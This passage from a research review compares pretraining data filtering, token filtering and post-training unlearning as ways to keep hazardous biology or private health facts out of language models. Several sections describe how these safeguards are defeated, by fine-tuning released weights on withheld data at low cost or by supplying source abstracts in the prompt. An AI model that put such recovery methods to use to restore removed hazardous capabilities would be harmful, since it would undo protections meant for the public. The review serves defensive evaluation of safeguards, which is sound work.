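The researchers released both the filtered and unfiltered models, so others can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered one. The filtered model works as a control because it has the same architecture and almost the same training data.

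### Content supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use content in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of one of the WMDP papers. They asked the questions with and without the abstract, and the filtered models did well when they had it.

A search tool that finds the right paper therefore restores much of what the filter took away. If a developer tests a filtered model without tools and then releases it with web search, a low score on that test is poor evidence of what users can get from the released model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the paper without the model, so the model may add little. Their argument is reasonable when the paper answers the question plainly, but less so when the user needs help understanding it or combining it with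 others.

Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use hazardous content in the prompt, so it complements filtering. However, none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract, which anyone can do once the weights are public.

### Removing words instead of documents

A web page about hospital design might contain one paragraph on treating infections, but a document filter has to keep or delete the whole page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to preserve biology, the subject most closely related to medicine.

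Their classifier judges each token in context, since "virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term. They tried two ways of handling flagged tokens. With loss masking, the model reads these tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. Token filtering harmed biology knowledge less than document filtering did when both reduced medical knowledge by the same amount.

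Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so even a moderate difference in loss can produce a ratio in the thousands. Still, the largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

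Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend for document filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects but stayed small on the others.

The trend may not continue in much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn the subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few that a search tool puts in its prompt.

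### Filtering compared with unlearning after training

Three studies measured how much text on the removed subject a model needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss. Of these, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removed biology from models trained on Wikipedia, and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medicine from models trained on educational web pages. The table gives the amount of text relative to document filtering, so a value below 1 means the safeguard was easier to undo than document filtering.

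| Study | RMU after training | Document filtering | Token filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | 0.15 | 1 | not tested |
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion | 0.67 | 1 | 2 with masking, 8.7 with removal |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion | 1.47, on an already filtered model | 1 | 2.16 with removal |

Filtering lasted longer than unlearning in both studies that compared them directly, although plain document filtering had only a modest advantage in Rathi and Radford's test. The value of 1.47 does not contradict this, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model whose training data had already been filtered to remove most of the subject, and RMU added a little resistance.

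The absolute amounts differ far more. Shilov and colleagues needed 85 million tokens to undo document filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi needed only 0.1 million. The choice of test text probably explains part of this. Glarou and Jaggi trained on web pages but measured loss on medical papers, so even their unfiltered model was not well fitted to the style of such papers. Some of the early improvement from fine-tuning on medical papers may come from learning that style. Fine-tuning the unfiltered model on the same papers would show how much. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested on Wikipedia, so style matters less in their results.

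Glarou and Jaggi also added unlearning to pretraining. Every 50 steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the documents that the filter had removed. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with the unfiltered one, 20 times as many as a model trained with filtering alone. Adding unlearning strengthens the recovery claim but weakens the influence claim, because the developer has used the removed documents to change the weights. The resulting model is also a poor substitute for one retrained without any version of the content.

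### Proteins with relatives left in the data

A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a text model learns from words. Proteins also have something like derivatives, because evolution has produced many sequences that are similar but not identical. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. One filter removed only the viral proteins, which made up 0.9 percent of the sequences. A broader filter also removed their close relatives, for a total of 4.8 percent.

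When the relatives stayed in the data, larger models still improved somewhat on viral proteins. The average correlation between the predicted effects of mutations on these proteins and laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, and by 0.071 with the narrower filter. The remaining data therefore supplied about 36 percent of the usual improvement, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 60 percent. For other proteins, the filtered models improved almost as much as the unfiltered ones.

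Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned filtered models on the viral sequences they had withheld. Average performance returned to the unfiltered level at every model size within 1.4 billion tokens. Larger models improved faster per step but had a larger gap to close. The largest took three to six times as much computing as one with 650 million parameters, but fine-tuning it still cost less than 80 dollars, excluding the cost of finding the sequences, most of which are public.

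This recovery was mostly new learning, because the fine-tuning data contained the missing sequences. Another experiment fine-tuned only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. This raised the average correlation of the largest model, trained with the broader filter, from 0.141 to 0.214 on viral proteins, closing 63 percent of the original gap to the unfiltered model. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. The original gap was about 0.116, so only about a fifth of it closed when both models were fine-tuned.

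Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences between model sizes may be due to chance. They estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs on the *Deep Ignorance* text models would cost about 50 dollars for someone who already had the data. O'Brien and colleagues see data as the main obstacle for an attacker, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to create.

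### Errors that the usual checks miss

A verifier has to know how much the filter missed before treating a filtered model as one trained without any version of the content. O'Brien and colleagues report that their keyword stage caught 98 percent of the target documents in a test set. Most of these documents were scientific papers and their rewrites as lectures, exams and articles, so the result is good evidence that the keyword stage catches derivatives that keep the technical vocabulary.

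It provides no such evidence about ordinary web pages. The test set included 1,027 web documents on the target subject, but the researchers drew them from pages that the keyword stage had already flagged, so that stage was bound to catch all of them. A page that explains the same content in everyday words could pass the filter without entering the test.

Even rare filtering errors matter in a corpus this large. The web corpus had about 410 million documents, and the strong filter kept about 375 million. If one in 100,000 of those contained relevant content, 3,750 derivatives would remain. A verifier could estimate the real number by checking a random sample of the documents that passed the filter, as it could after a corpus search.

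Missing even a few documents can considerably weaken the effect of filtering. In an experiment by Shilov and colleagues with children's stories in English and Spanish, filtering quickly got worse at keeping a small model from learning Spanish once even a few Spanish stories got through. Rathi and Radford found that when their labels were mostly right, a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removal helped, but it also removed more harmless text.

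Another approach gives the subject its own part of the model. Shilov and colleagues let documents labelled as Spanish change only a small set of weights, which they set to zero after training. When 20 percent of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label, the finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on about 1 million Spanish tokens. The unlabelled documents had mostly changed the same small set of weights. Roland and colleagues also found that, when only part of the data had labels, their version of this approach removed a subject far better than filtering did.

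A low score can also come from a test that is too close to the filter. O'Brien and colleagues took their keywords from a set of papers that includes some used to write the WMDP questions. The filter is therefore likely to be strongest on exactly what WMDP covers, and the score gives less information about neighbouring topics. One of Glarou and Jaggi's tests has a similar weakness, because the same classifier chose both the documents to remove and the medical documents for the test. Any kind of medical text it failed to recognise would stay in the training data and be missing from the test. Glarou and Jaggi avoid this problem by also testing on medical papers and exam questions from other sources.

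O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false versions of the WMDP papers, expecting this to reduce their knowledge further, but it often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

### The cost to neighbouring subjects

General-knowledge scores hardly changed in most of these studies, but averages over many subjects can hide damage to those close to the removed one. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter removed the 20 percent of the corpus with the most medical content. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on correct answers rose by 1.27 for medical questions, 0.44 for biology questions and only 0.03 for general questions. Shilov and colleagues found that a strict filter, which removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science along with biology, also made the model worse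 at those subjects, but its effect was slightly harder to undo, taking 92 million tokens instead of 85 million.

Filtering out hazardous biology may remove documents that vaccine researchers need. A company could train a separate, unfiltered model for them, but every combination of permitted subjects would need its own training run. Roland and colleagues trained one model with a removable module for each subject, using a fifth of the computing needed to train five separately filtered models. Switching off a module gave results close to those of filtering, so this may also become a way to obtain an approximate comparison model with less computing.

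### Why one person's fact is harder to filter

Filtering works best when the developer knows before training what to leave out. A company can decide in advance to exclude hazardous biology, but the woman with epilepsy sends her request after the model exists, when filtering would mean retraining it. *Pristine Models* (2026), which tests a pretraining method on image generators, recommends such methods for restrictions known in advance and leaves later ones to unlearning.

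A filter for her diagnosis would also have few examples to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues had tens of thousands of papers on their subject, while only a handful of pages mention her illness. If the company filtered out epilepsy as a subject, the model would lose information that other patients need. A filter for her name would miss pages that describe her without naming her, and neither filter would reliably remove scattered hints about her diagnosis.

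A company could do more for her by filtering out health details about private individuals before anyone makes a request. Token filtering seems well suited because it could remove the diagnosis from the news item and leave the sentence about her charity work. The classifier would have to distinguish private people from public ones, and a patient's own published memoir from a stranger's gossip. These experiments did not test those distinctions, which are probably much harder to learn than the difference between medicine and other subjects.
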